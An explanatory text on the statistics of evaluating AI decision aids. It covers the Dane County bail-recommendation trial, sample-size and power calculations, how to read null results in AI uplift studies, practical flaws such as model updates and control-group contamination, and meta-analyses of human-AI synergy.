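The number of people in each group of 1,000 who would stay out of trouble if released must be between 560 and 860. It is at least 560 because that many people in one group were released and stayed out of trouble, and at most 860 because 140 others in that group offended. Within that range, the judge's error rate without advice could be anything from 14% to 44%. The trial can still measure how much the advice changed the judge's performance, though not how good the judge is.

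Researchers can score each case 1 if the judge released someone who offended, −1 if the judge released someone who didn't, and 0 if the judge set bail. The average score is −0.42 without advice and −0.35 with it, again a difference of 0.07. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference between these averages also accounts for chance differences in how many safe people each group contains.

The two mistakes may not be equally bad. If a release followed by a new offence is c times as bad as unnecessary bail, this advice changes total loss by 135 − 65c, so it would be worthwhile for c above about 2.1.

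### When the calculation goes wrong

The cancellation works only if the court provides the advice at random. Suppose a clerk instead prints the recommendation mainly for cases that look serious, so the group with advice has 650 safe people per 1,000 and the other group has 700. The formula treats these numbers as equal, so it counts 50 safe people who don't exist as wrongly held on bail. It gives 70 extra errors when the real difference is 20.

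The advice must also affect arrested people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who changes an arrested person's behaviour by telling them about the recommendation. Suppose hearing the recommendation persuades 20 released people per 1,000 not to offend, while the judge releases the same people as before. The first term of the formula falls by 20 and the share of safe releases rises by 20, so the formula gives 40 fewer errors even though the judge's decisions haven't improved.

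Conditions of release could cause a similar problem. Judges in Dane County can impose monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which the analysis leaves out. If the recommendation led a judge to attach more of these conditions to signature bonds, it could change how defendants behave even when the choice between signature bond and bail stayed the same.

Finally, advice in one case must not change decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests to make this more plausible.

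The data can sometimes show that the assumptions fail. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people in one group are released and stay out of trouble, while 350 of 1,000 in the other are released and offend. The two shares add up to 105%, which could happen only by chance if the groups are alike and the advice has no direct effect on behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a more detailed check of this kind in their supplement. Passing it doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because the clerk's selection in the example above would violate them without producing an impossible total.

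The method does not assume that researchers know everything that influenced the judge. The judge can respond to a tone of voice or a lawyer's remark without biasing the comparison, because these are equally common in both groups. Some earlier studies instead compared strict and lenient judges who received similar cases more or less at random. Their standard method assumes that strict judges would impose bail on everyone whom lenient judges would, which may be false when judges worry about different things.

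Researchers can also use the formula without a randomised trial, but they must assume that they have recorded and adjusted for everything that affected both who got the advice and how the cases turned out.

### Comparing the judge with the AI alone

A court usually can't let an AI set bail alone just for an experiment, but it can compute the AI's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The judge and the AI would make the same mistakes where they agree, so any difference in their error rates comes from the cases where they disagree.

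Suppose the judge and the AI disagree in 300 of the 1,000 cases decided without advice. In 200 of them, the AI recommended bail but the judge released the person. We know that 130 of these people stayed out of trouble and 70 offended. The AI alone would therefore have made 130 errors in these 200 cases, 60 more than the judge.

In the other 100 cases, the AI recommended release but the judge imposed bail, so nobody knows whether these people would have offended if released. The AI would have avoided 100 of the judge's mistakes if all of them were safe to release, and made 100 new ones if all of them would have offended. The AI alone would therefore make somewhere between 40 fewer and 160 more errors than the judge. These two limits are called bounds, and a larger trial would not bring them together, because it still would not show what happens when people in such cases are released.

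Bounds can still answer part of the question. The AI alone would impose bail on at least 30 more safe people than the judge, because it would impose bail on 130 whom the judge released without it and spare at most 100 whom the judge did not. It could produce anywhere from 70 fewer to 30 more releases followed by a new offence, so the bounds don't show whether that number would rise or fall.

Data from the group with advice can narrow the bounds. People for whom the AI recommends release are alike in both groups, so if the judge releases more of them in one group, the behaviour of those released provides evidence about the missing outcomes in the other. Information about each case, such as the defendant's age and past convictions, can narrow the bounds further. The bounds are narrowest when the judge rarely imposes bail on people the AI recommends releasing.

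The approach also works for an AI that was not used in the trial, as long as someone can compute what it would have recommended in each case.

### The Dane County trial

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. The first two scores have six levels, and the third is a yes-or-no flag. The instrument uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. The instrument is AI only in the broad sense of a data-driven algorithm, and it is much simpler than a chatbot.

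The court randomly chose the hearings at which the judge saw the assessment. In a preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give counts for 1,891 first arrests.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and instrument both chose a bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and instrument both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a bond, instrument bail | 195 | 162 |
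| Judge chose bail, instrument a bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The recommendation influenced the judge, who disagreed with it 5.6 percentage points less often when it was provided (standard error 2.0, 95% interval roughly 2 to 10). The judge imposed bail about as often with the recommendation (25.6% of hearings) as without it (25.2%), so the recommendation seems to have changed who was given bail rather than how many people were.

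These changes didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall error rate, in unnecessary bail or in releases followed by a new crime. They also found none when they looked separately at men, women, white and non-white people. The preprint reports all three outcomes that the instrument predicts, while the main text of the published version covers only new crimes, but the conclusion about the recommendation is the same in both.

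The published paper charts the 95% intervals for these differences but doesn't give the numbers in the main text. The size of the trial gives a rough idea of their width. If a quarter of the people released committed a new crime, a simple comparison of the two groups would have an interval of about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the characteristics of each case, which should make their intervals somewhat narrower.

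Even so, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the recommendation only moved the judge towards agreeing with it, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. The error rate could then have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points, and only if every change corrected a mistake. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence that the recommendation had no effect.

Following the instrument's recommendation in every hearing would have been harsher than the judge's decisions. The instrument recommended bail in 36% of hearings, and the bounds show that this policy would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear difference in releases followed by a new crime.

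They conclude that the instrument is less accurate than the judge, but their results for new crimes support this only in part. The instrument's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white people, but not for all people combined. Across all cases, the judge is clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The comparison is inconclusive if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the instrument was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

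Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide each case from the same information that the instrument uses. Like the instrument, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, without a clear difference in releases followed by a new crime. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about what a language model could do with a full transcript of the hearing. The test also used only one prompt, and a different description of the judge's task might have made the model more lenient.

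### When to show a recommendation

Advice that doesn't help on average may still help in some cases. Suppose the advice in the invented trial prevents 10 errors among people with a violence flag and adds 80 among everyone else, for a net increase of 70. A court that showed the advice only in flagged cases would make 10 fewer errors than with no advice.

To find such a rule, Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the cancellation formula to different kinds of cases and search for the rule with the lowest overall loss. They consider only two sets of simple rules based on the three risk scores. In the first set, a rule that shows the recommendation at some scores must also show it at all higher scores, while in the second it must also show it at all lower scores. Without these limits, a rule could fit chance patterns in the data.

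Deciding when a judge should follow the AI is harder, because some of the relevant outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a rule that replaces the judge's decision with the AI's only for groups of cases where this would lower the loss even in the worst case, in which every missing outcome counts against the AI, so the judge keeps the decision wherever the evidence is unclear.

For new crimes, both published rules select only people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. The gains are small. Showing the recommendation only in those cases lowers the estimated error rate by 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. Following it only in those cases lowers the worst-case error rate by 0.4 points compared with leaving every decision to the judge.

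The preprint's results give a reason to be cautious about the first rule. The best rule of the opposite kind, which favours showing the recommendation for people with low scores, lowers the estimated error rate for new crimes by almost as much, 0.85 points. For missed court dates, the opposite kind of rule has a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the first kind. The preprint also uses the same data to choose each rule and to estimate its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A court would need to test a rule on new cases before relying on it.

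### Other judges, other tools and the aims of bail

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of the method rather than as final findings. The results cover one judge in one county, deciding with and without the recommendation. A less experienced judge might gain more from the instrument, and a judge who trusted it more might impose more unnecessary bail.

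Evidence on bail tools elsewhere is mixed. The supplement describes four before-and-after studies of reforms that included the Public Safety Assessment. Two found that releases without a deposit rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed court dates or new crime. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. The fourth found a long-term rise in missed court dates. Other parts of the reforms, or unrelated changes in the same years, could explain any of these results.

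The supplement also mentions an earlier randomised trial of a simpler risk tool, in which the share of people released without a deposit rose from 14% to 60% with no significant change in missed court dates. That trial combined the tool with telephone reminders, so it can't isolate the tool's effect either.

The definition of a correct decision is also narrower than the aims of bail. It depends only on what a person would do under a signature bond, not on whether cash bail would have prevented it. The method therefore counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a new crime under a signature bond. This includes a man who can't pay and stays in jail, where he commits no crime, and a man who pays, goes free and commits the crime anyway.

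Taking this into account would require knowing what each person would do under either decision, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this needs stronger assumptions. A judge also has to weigh court attendance and the harm that jail does to people awaiting trial. A recommendation could help with these aims without reducing the error rate for new crimes, for instance by sparing people from jail when bail would not have prevented the crime.

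## Sample size, changing models and other limits on what a study can show

The trial in Dane County covered nearly 1,900 hearings and could still have missed a modest benefit. Before a trial, researchers can calculate how many decisions they need to detect an effect of a given size. Even a large trial can mislead if the AI changes partway through, if the control group secretly uses it, or if the participants differ from the people who will use it at work.

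### How many decisions a trial needs

A p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one found if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result if the AI has an effect of a given size.

Suppose a clinic expects an AI to raise the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 75% and wants 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of decisions it needs in each group is

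n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where z₁ depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05) and z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects require very large trials. A rise from 70% to 80% needs only about 290 decisions per group. A stricter threshold also requires more data. At 0.005, z₁ is 2.81, and a rise from 70% to 75% needs about 2,120 decisions per group.

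The formula holds only if decisions are independent. But a skilled doctor tends to do well on all her cases, so ten decisions by one doctor contain less information than one decision by each of ten doctors. If each doctor makes m decisions and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same doctor, the clinic must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten decisions per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, that factor is 1.9.

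| Decisions per doctor | Decisions needed per group | Doctors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 2,375 | 238 |
| 50 | 7,375 | 148 |
| 100 | 13,625 | 136 |

Giving each doctor more cases helps less and less. Even with unlimited cases per doctor, the clinic would need 125 doctors per group. A crossover trial, where every doctor works both with and without the AI, would need far fewer. The clinic can only guess ρ beforehand unless earlier trials have published it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that trials do so.

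Many trials are too small by these figures. The same guidelines recommend that researchers with no better information plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and a significance threshold of 0.005. With one score per person and 80% power, that requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people evenly into two groups would detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations about 55% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, and about 24% of the time at 0.005.

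Low power also makes significant results misleading. If 55 doctors per group make one decision each, the difference between groups must be about 17 percentage points to reach significance at 0.05. If the true gain is 5 points, a trial of this size will usually miss it. Any significant gain it does find will be at least three times the true one, an exaggeration statisticians call the winner's curse.

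Comparing uplift between two kinds of people takes still more data. Suppose half of the clinic's doctors are novices, and the clinic wants to know whether they gain more than experts. The uplift for each kind of doctor is estimated from half the data, which doubles the variance, and subtracting one uplift from the other doubles it again. To detect a 5-point difference in uplift with the same power as a 5-point uplift, the clinic needs about four times as many decisions, or 5,000 per group.

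A clinic that can't recruit more doctors for a trial can get more precise results by testing the ones it has beforehand and adjusting for differences in skill that arose by chance. If the test predicts a third of the variation in results, the adjustment improves precision as much as a 50% larger sample would. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how language models can produce predictors for this kind of adjustment from text and other material that standard statistics can't handle. In one setting, where the outcome was a research paper's citation count, the gain in precision matched that of a sample nearly 50% larger. Inaccurate predictions don't improve precision, but they don't bias the estimate.

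### People and cases are both samples

The clinic wants to know how future doctors will do on future patients, but its trial includes only a sample of doctors and a sample of cases. A trial can have plenty of cases and far too few doctors, or the reverse.

Even if thousands of doctors judge the same ten cases, the estimate of uplift can be imprecise, because the AI may correct a common mistake on some cases and mislead nearly everyone on others. If uplift varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten cases has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The 95% interval for average uplift on future cases therefore extends at least 12 points either side of the estimate. With 100 cases, it would extend about 4 points.

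Roughly, the uncertainty has three parts:

(standard error)² = P/people + C/cases + E/decisions

Here P and C measure how much results vary between people and between cases, and E is the remaining noise. More decisions by the same people on the same cases reduce only the contribution from E. An analysis that ignores C can report a very narrow interval, but that interval applies only to the ten cases in the trial. The bail trial had the opposite problem, with many hearings but only one judge.

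One inexpensive solution is to build a large pool of cases and give each doctor a different random selection. The number of decisions stays the same, but the result depends much less on any single case.

### How to read a null result

A null result, one that isn't statistically significant, is evidence against an effect only if the trial would probably have detected that effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a null result can be weak evidence when few participants succeed.

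In one study, researchers asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing three particular tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

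The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times as high. Only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The p-value of 0.76 came from a one-sided test for a benefit, which can't provide evidence of harm.

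The trial was imprecise because its planners expected many more people to succeed than did. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

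A rough calculation from the counts puts the difference between the groups between −10 and 7 percentage points, so the 22-point gain that the planners assumed is very unlikely. But their assumption also implied that AI would roughly double the success rate, which is still well inside the interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates. So an employer who needs more people to succeed can conclude that this AI wouldn't have helped much, but a safety evaluator who worries about a few rare successes can't conclude that it made no difference.

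After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Using the same model, they estimated the probability that AI helps at about 86%. They treated both people and tasks as samples because the estimate applies to people and tasks outside the trial.

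The observed ratio of 0.79 is for completing three particular tasks, and the model's estimate of 1.42 is for a typical single task, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But the model's estimate for those same three tasks is 1.32, not 0.79, so it relies heavily on the other data and on its assumptions. Because the model was not part of the original plan, its results are more useful as ideas for the next trial than as firm conclusions.

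Other results also hint at a benefit. On one task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025), but leaving out people who missed sessions can bias the comparison, because the AI may have influenced who kept coming. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who got stuck early in a task also missed all of its later steps.

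The trial found no clear effect on the main outcome. Its results make a very large benefit unlikely but are consistent with moderate help or some harm, so it would be wrong to report either that AI gave novices no uplift or that it raised their success by 42%.

Researchers who want to show that an AI makes no important difference can use an equivalence test. Before the trial, they decide how large a difference would matter, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. To show that an AI changes a 70% success rate by less than 2 percentage points in either direction, a trial with 80% power would need about 9,000 independent decisions per group, even if the AI had no effect.

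### Whether to test for significance at all

Researchers disagree about how much weight formal statistical tests should have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from May 2026, asks for a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The reasons for a strict threshold are that the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and early false findings could influence both later studies and decisions about deployment.

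A stricter threshold matters most if few AI tools have any effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 tools with 80% power, and only 100 of the tools make a difference. They will detect 80 of them. At a threshold of 0.05, they will also report an effect for about 45 of the 900 tools that have none, so 36% of their findings will be false. At a threshold of 0.005, about 5% of their findings will be false.

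But keeping the same power at a threshold of 0.005 takes about 70% more data. A clinic that used the stricter threshold but kept 1,250 decisions per group would have only a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%. In safety research, a stricter threshold can wrongly favour a developer that wants to show its model doesn't help people cause harm, because it makes null results more common. In that case, evaluators should check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is low enough to be safe.

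Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject formal testing for such studies. They ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an AI chatbot completed the procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the chatbot group and three in the internet group had completed it.

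They argue that a test wouldn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is too hard to measure, and regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They say researchers should instead record what people do at each step and give these observations as much weight as the numbers. For example, volunteers who tried an early version with voice and video found that the AI often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, a problem that a success rate would not have revealed.

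Their argument about differences between people is also a reason to use statistics, because the more people differ, the more easily one group of five outperforms another by luck. If the AI had no effect, random assignment would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. With ten participants, even five successes against none would give a two-sided p-value of 0.008, so no result could have met the guidelines' threshold.

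The pilot's design suits description better than measurement. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them continue so that the researchers could watch more of the procedure. As a result, the success rates partly reflect the experts' help. For larger studies, the researchers suggest splitting a procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would improve both description and measurement, because early failures would no longer hide what happens later.

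They also propose a rule for sample size. If the kind of person under study has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, which they consider enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But it is unclear how giving up relates to succeeding. And if an event happens to 1 person in 100, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of including no cases.

Rich description is best for finding out what goes wrong, improving an interface and choosing what to measure in a larger trial, but it can't show that an AI caused better results. Anyone deciding whether to release or buy a system needs an estimate of its effect and the uncertainty around it. Paskov and colleagues note that some AI developers have already committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations.

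The two positions also have more in common than they seem to. Researchers following the guidelines would treat p-values as a matter of degree, report effect sizes with intervals, and collect chat logs and interviews to explain the results. Researchers can also drop significance thresholds and still use random assignment and intervals. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

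Researchers can sensibly observe a small pilot group first and then run a large trial with one main outcome. But the pilot can't provide reliable success rates for planning the trial. If one of five people succeeds, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 62%. Hong and colleagues ran pilots but still overestimated how many people would succeed, and they suggest larger pilots in future.

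### How trials go wrong in practice

A large sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a flawed comparison. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 practitioners about such flaws in July and August 2025. Most of the 16 worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews can therefore identify problems but can't establish how common they are.

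**Model updates.** An expert preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name hadn't changed. If such an update comes halfway through a trial and cuts the uplift from 10 points to 2, the trial's average will be 6, which is wrong for both versions. If novices take part before the update and experts after it, researchers may mistake the update's effect for a difference between novices and experts. In the novice trial, participants received new models on study days 28 and 35 as companies released them, so the result applies to access to a changing set of models.

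Researchers can prevent the model from changing mid-study by using a fixed version. They need the developer's cooperation until the study ends, and by then the public may be using something else. A short trial also reduces the risk of a change, but it can't show how people adapt over months.

Participants assigned to work without AI can easily use it anyway, which contaminates the control group. In the novice trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI tools, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The problem may be worse online, where nobody can watch participants. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The best models averaged more than 80% accuracy, and the cheapest scored above 60% for less than five cents per task.

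Removing control group members who secretly use the AI can distort a study's result more than leaving them in. Suppose the AI raises everyone's score by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. Without it, these people would score 50% and the rest of the group 75%.

| Treatment of the rule-breakers | Control group's score | AI group's score | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
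| Nobody breaks the rules | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Rule-breakers stay in the analysis | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| Researchers remove them | 75% | 80% | 5 |

Removing cheaters from the control group makes that group look better because it takes out the weakest participants but leaves similar people in the AI group. Practitioners also suggested letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty at the end of a study, but this reveals the size of the problem only if people are honest. Blocking AI on the study's computers prevents more cheating, but the restrictions can make the work unrealistic. The novice trial, for example, also blocked email and messaging, which people would normally use to ask for help. Bonuses for good results encourage effort but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

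**Uneven skill with AI.** An expert from an AI company said that people who have never used such tools may show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of practice. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the chatbots to analyse. Researchers can train participants, but the result then applies to trained users. If only the AI group gets the training, researchers also can't separate its effect from that of the AI. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same four-hour course before random assignment. Researchers can also balance the groups on skill without training anyone, but they need a much larger sample to compare skilled with unskilled users.

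People who know they are in the control group may give up because they feel disadvantaged, which exaggerates the uplift, or work harder to prove themselves, which reduces it. In the novice trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to find it less helpful. Researchers can at least keep judges from knowing who had the AI, though this requires extra staff. In that trial, two coordinators who took no part in the judging collected and mixed the samples.

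**Unrepresentative participants.** In the novice trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. A practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. If an AI adds 12 points for novices and 2 for experts, a sample with 80% novices will show an uplift of 10 points. In a firm where 30% of staff are novices, the uplift would be about 5. Researchers can reweight the results to match the firm, but the estimate then depends mostly on the few experts in the sample, which makes it much less precise. Reweighting can't account for people whom nobody can recruit, such as real attackers.

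Finding no uplift on one task doesn't rule it out on others, and one of the interviewed experts warned that readers of safety studies tend to forget this. A task can also be so easy that people without AI already score near the maximum and have little room to improve. Using several varied tasks gives a better picture, but it takes longer and leaves fewer participants for each task. Practitioners proposed shared libraries of tasks to divide the cost. However, if the tasks become public, later models may be trained on the answers, and participants may already have seen the tasks.

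Fixing one flaw in a study often makes another worse. A supervised two-hour session with a fixed model and blocked websites allows a clean comparison, but hardly anyone does that kind of work. A three-month office trial is more realistic, but it gives colleagues time to share advice and developers time to change the model. It therefore helps to have several trials with different weaknesses. If a laboratory test and an office trial both find a gain of about 5 points, the gain is less likely to be due to contamination in the office or artificial tasks in the laboratory.

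### What a result still says after newer models appear

By the time a trial is published, people may be using other models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records of medical research on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. The median randomised trial studied a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. For preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, the figure was three months.

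Slow research only partly explains why randomised trials study older models. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% studied a family of models that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at families still being updated, the randomised trials were no further behind than other studies. They conclude that the gap comes mostly from researchers' choice of model. That comparison includes only 22 randomised trials, so it could miss a moderate delay.

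Only half of the randomised trials that named a model also identified the version or gave equivalent details. Since the analysis finds models through titles and abstracts, some of the others may give the version elsewhere in the paper. If a paper doesn't give it at all, readers can't tell which system the result applies to or repeat the trial with it.

A newer model may help people less than an older one did, so an old result is not a reliable minimum. The newer model may refuse requests that its predecessor accepted, or may have improved only on things its users already know. People may also trust it more and check it less. On the other hand, the benefit from the same model may grow as users learn to use it better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, or the effect of models with additional tools.

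Some findings from a trial stay useful longer than its estimate of uplift. The control group's score shows how hard the tasks are without AI, as long as people's skills and other tools stay about the same. The correlation between decisions by the same person helps later researchers choose a sample size. Researchers can also use chat logs to find problems that a better model may not solve, such as users leaving out important facts. Finally, a trial shows whether its method works, including whether the control group followed the rules and whether graders agreed.

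To keep a study useful for longer, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing it so that researchers can replace the model. They could repeat the trial with each important new model, keeping the same tasks, scoring and recruitment. But a later trial also has different participants, who may have more practice with AI. Testing the old model again separates the effect of the new model from the effect of such other changes. Suppose the old model gave an uplift of 10 points in the original trial and gives 13 in the new one, while the new model gives 16. Apart from chance, 3 points of the 6-point increase come from the new model and 3 from other changes. Retesting the old model requires a third group of participants, and the developer must still offer that model.

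Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a cheaper approach. Researchers would run a few large trials, find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, and turn these into a test they can give every new model without recruiting anyone. Such a test could show whether a new model still invents buttons, but not whether people would ask the right question or believe the answer. In ChatBench, the accuracy of models working alone only moderately predicted the accuracy of people using them, so researchers would still have to check the test against new trials with people from time to time.

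## What experiments on assisted decisions have found

A single trial covers one AI, a few tasks and one group of people, so researchers also combine many trials in a meta-analysis. They average the effects and look for trial features that go with larger or smaller ones. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which separates augmentation from synergy, is one such meta-analysis.

### The average of 106 experiments

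Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers describe 106 experiments, which yield 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
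| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people working alone. The negative synergy means that, on the measures these experiments used, the pair did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

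In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. About 85% of the effect sizes come from decision tasks and about 10% from creation tasks. The average effect for creation tasks is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision tasks the human and the AI each made the whole decision.

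These averages combine experiments with very different results. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 93.8% for augmentation and 97.7% for synergy. If half of all experiments had a synergy of 0.50 and the other half −0.96, the average would be −0.23, even though no experiment had a result near that. The 95% interval describes the uncertainty of the average, not the range in which the next experiment will fall. A hospital therefore can't use −0.23 to forecast the synergy it would get with its own AI.

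Part of the negative synergy may also arise because researchers compare the pair with the higher of the two solo scores. Suppose the human alone, the AI alone and the pair would all score 75% in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher solo score will then average 76.7%, because taking the higher one favours lucky results. The pair still averages 75%, so measured synergy averages −1.7 points although the true value is zero. This bias matters when the human and the AI are about equally good, but nearly disappears when one is much better.

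### When the human or the AI is better alone

The average synergy was 0.46 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66) when the human alone beat the AI alone, and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) when the AI alone was better. People still did much better with the stronger AIs than without them, with an augmentation of 0.74.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People who are better at a task than the AI may also be better at judging when to trust it.

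That may be true, but the same reversal can occur when people judge advice equally well in both situations. Suppose doctors who get 750 of 1,000 cases right on their own work first with a weak AI and then with a strong one. Whenever they disagree with either AI, they accept 70% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 750 | 750 |
| AI alone | 700 | 900 |
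| Cases where only the AI is right | 80 | 200 |
| Cases where only the doctors are right | 130 | 50 |
| Right switches | 56 | 140 |
| Wrong switches | 39 | 15 |
| Doctors with AI | 767 | 875 |
| Augmentation | +17 | +125 |
| Synergy | +17 | −25 |

The strong AI helps the doctors far more, but in 60 of 200 cases they reject its right advice and keep a wrong answer, while they avoid only 35 of its mistakes. So synergy turns negative, although the doctors' discernment hasn't changed. To tell this explanation apart from the one Vaccaro and colleagues propose, researchers need to know how often people switched to right advice and how often to wrong advice, which can't be worked out from average scores.

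One way to avoid the problem is to divide the work beforehand, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better. Just three of the experiments tried this. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true value could easily be negative.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were classifiers and other predictive models rather than chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore pooled experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Their collection hardly overlaps with the earlier one and contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, as of October 2026.

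| | Earlier collection | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

People with generative AI again did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The intervals overlap widely and the experiments differ in many ways, so the lower synergy doesn't show that collaboration has become worse. When the researchers removed 8 of the 54 synergy experiments as outliers, average synergy rose to −0.20, which was still clearly negative.

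Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. The other experiments can show whether AI assistance improved people's decisions, but not whether people using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

The augmentation figure also covers more than decision quality. It combines accuracy, creative quality and speed, so writing the same report in half the time counts as an improvement. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that small experiments without a gain are less likely to be published. A standard correction found no missing experiments, but the researchers say this doesn't prove that none are missing.

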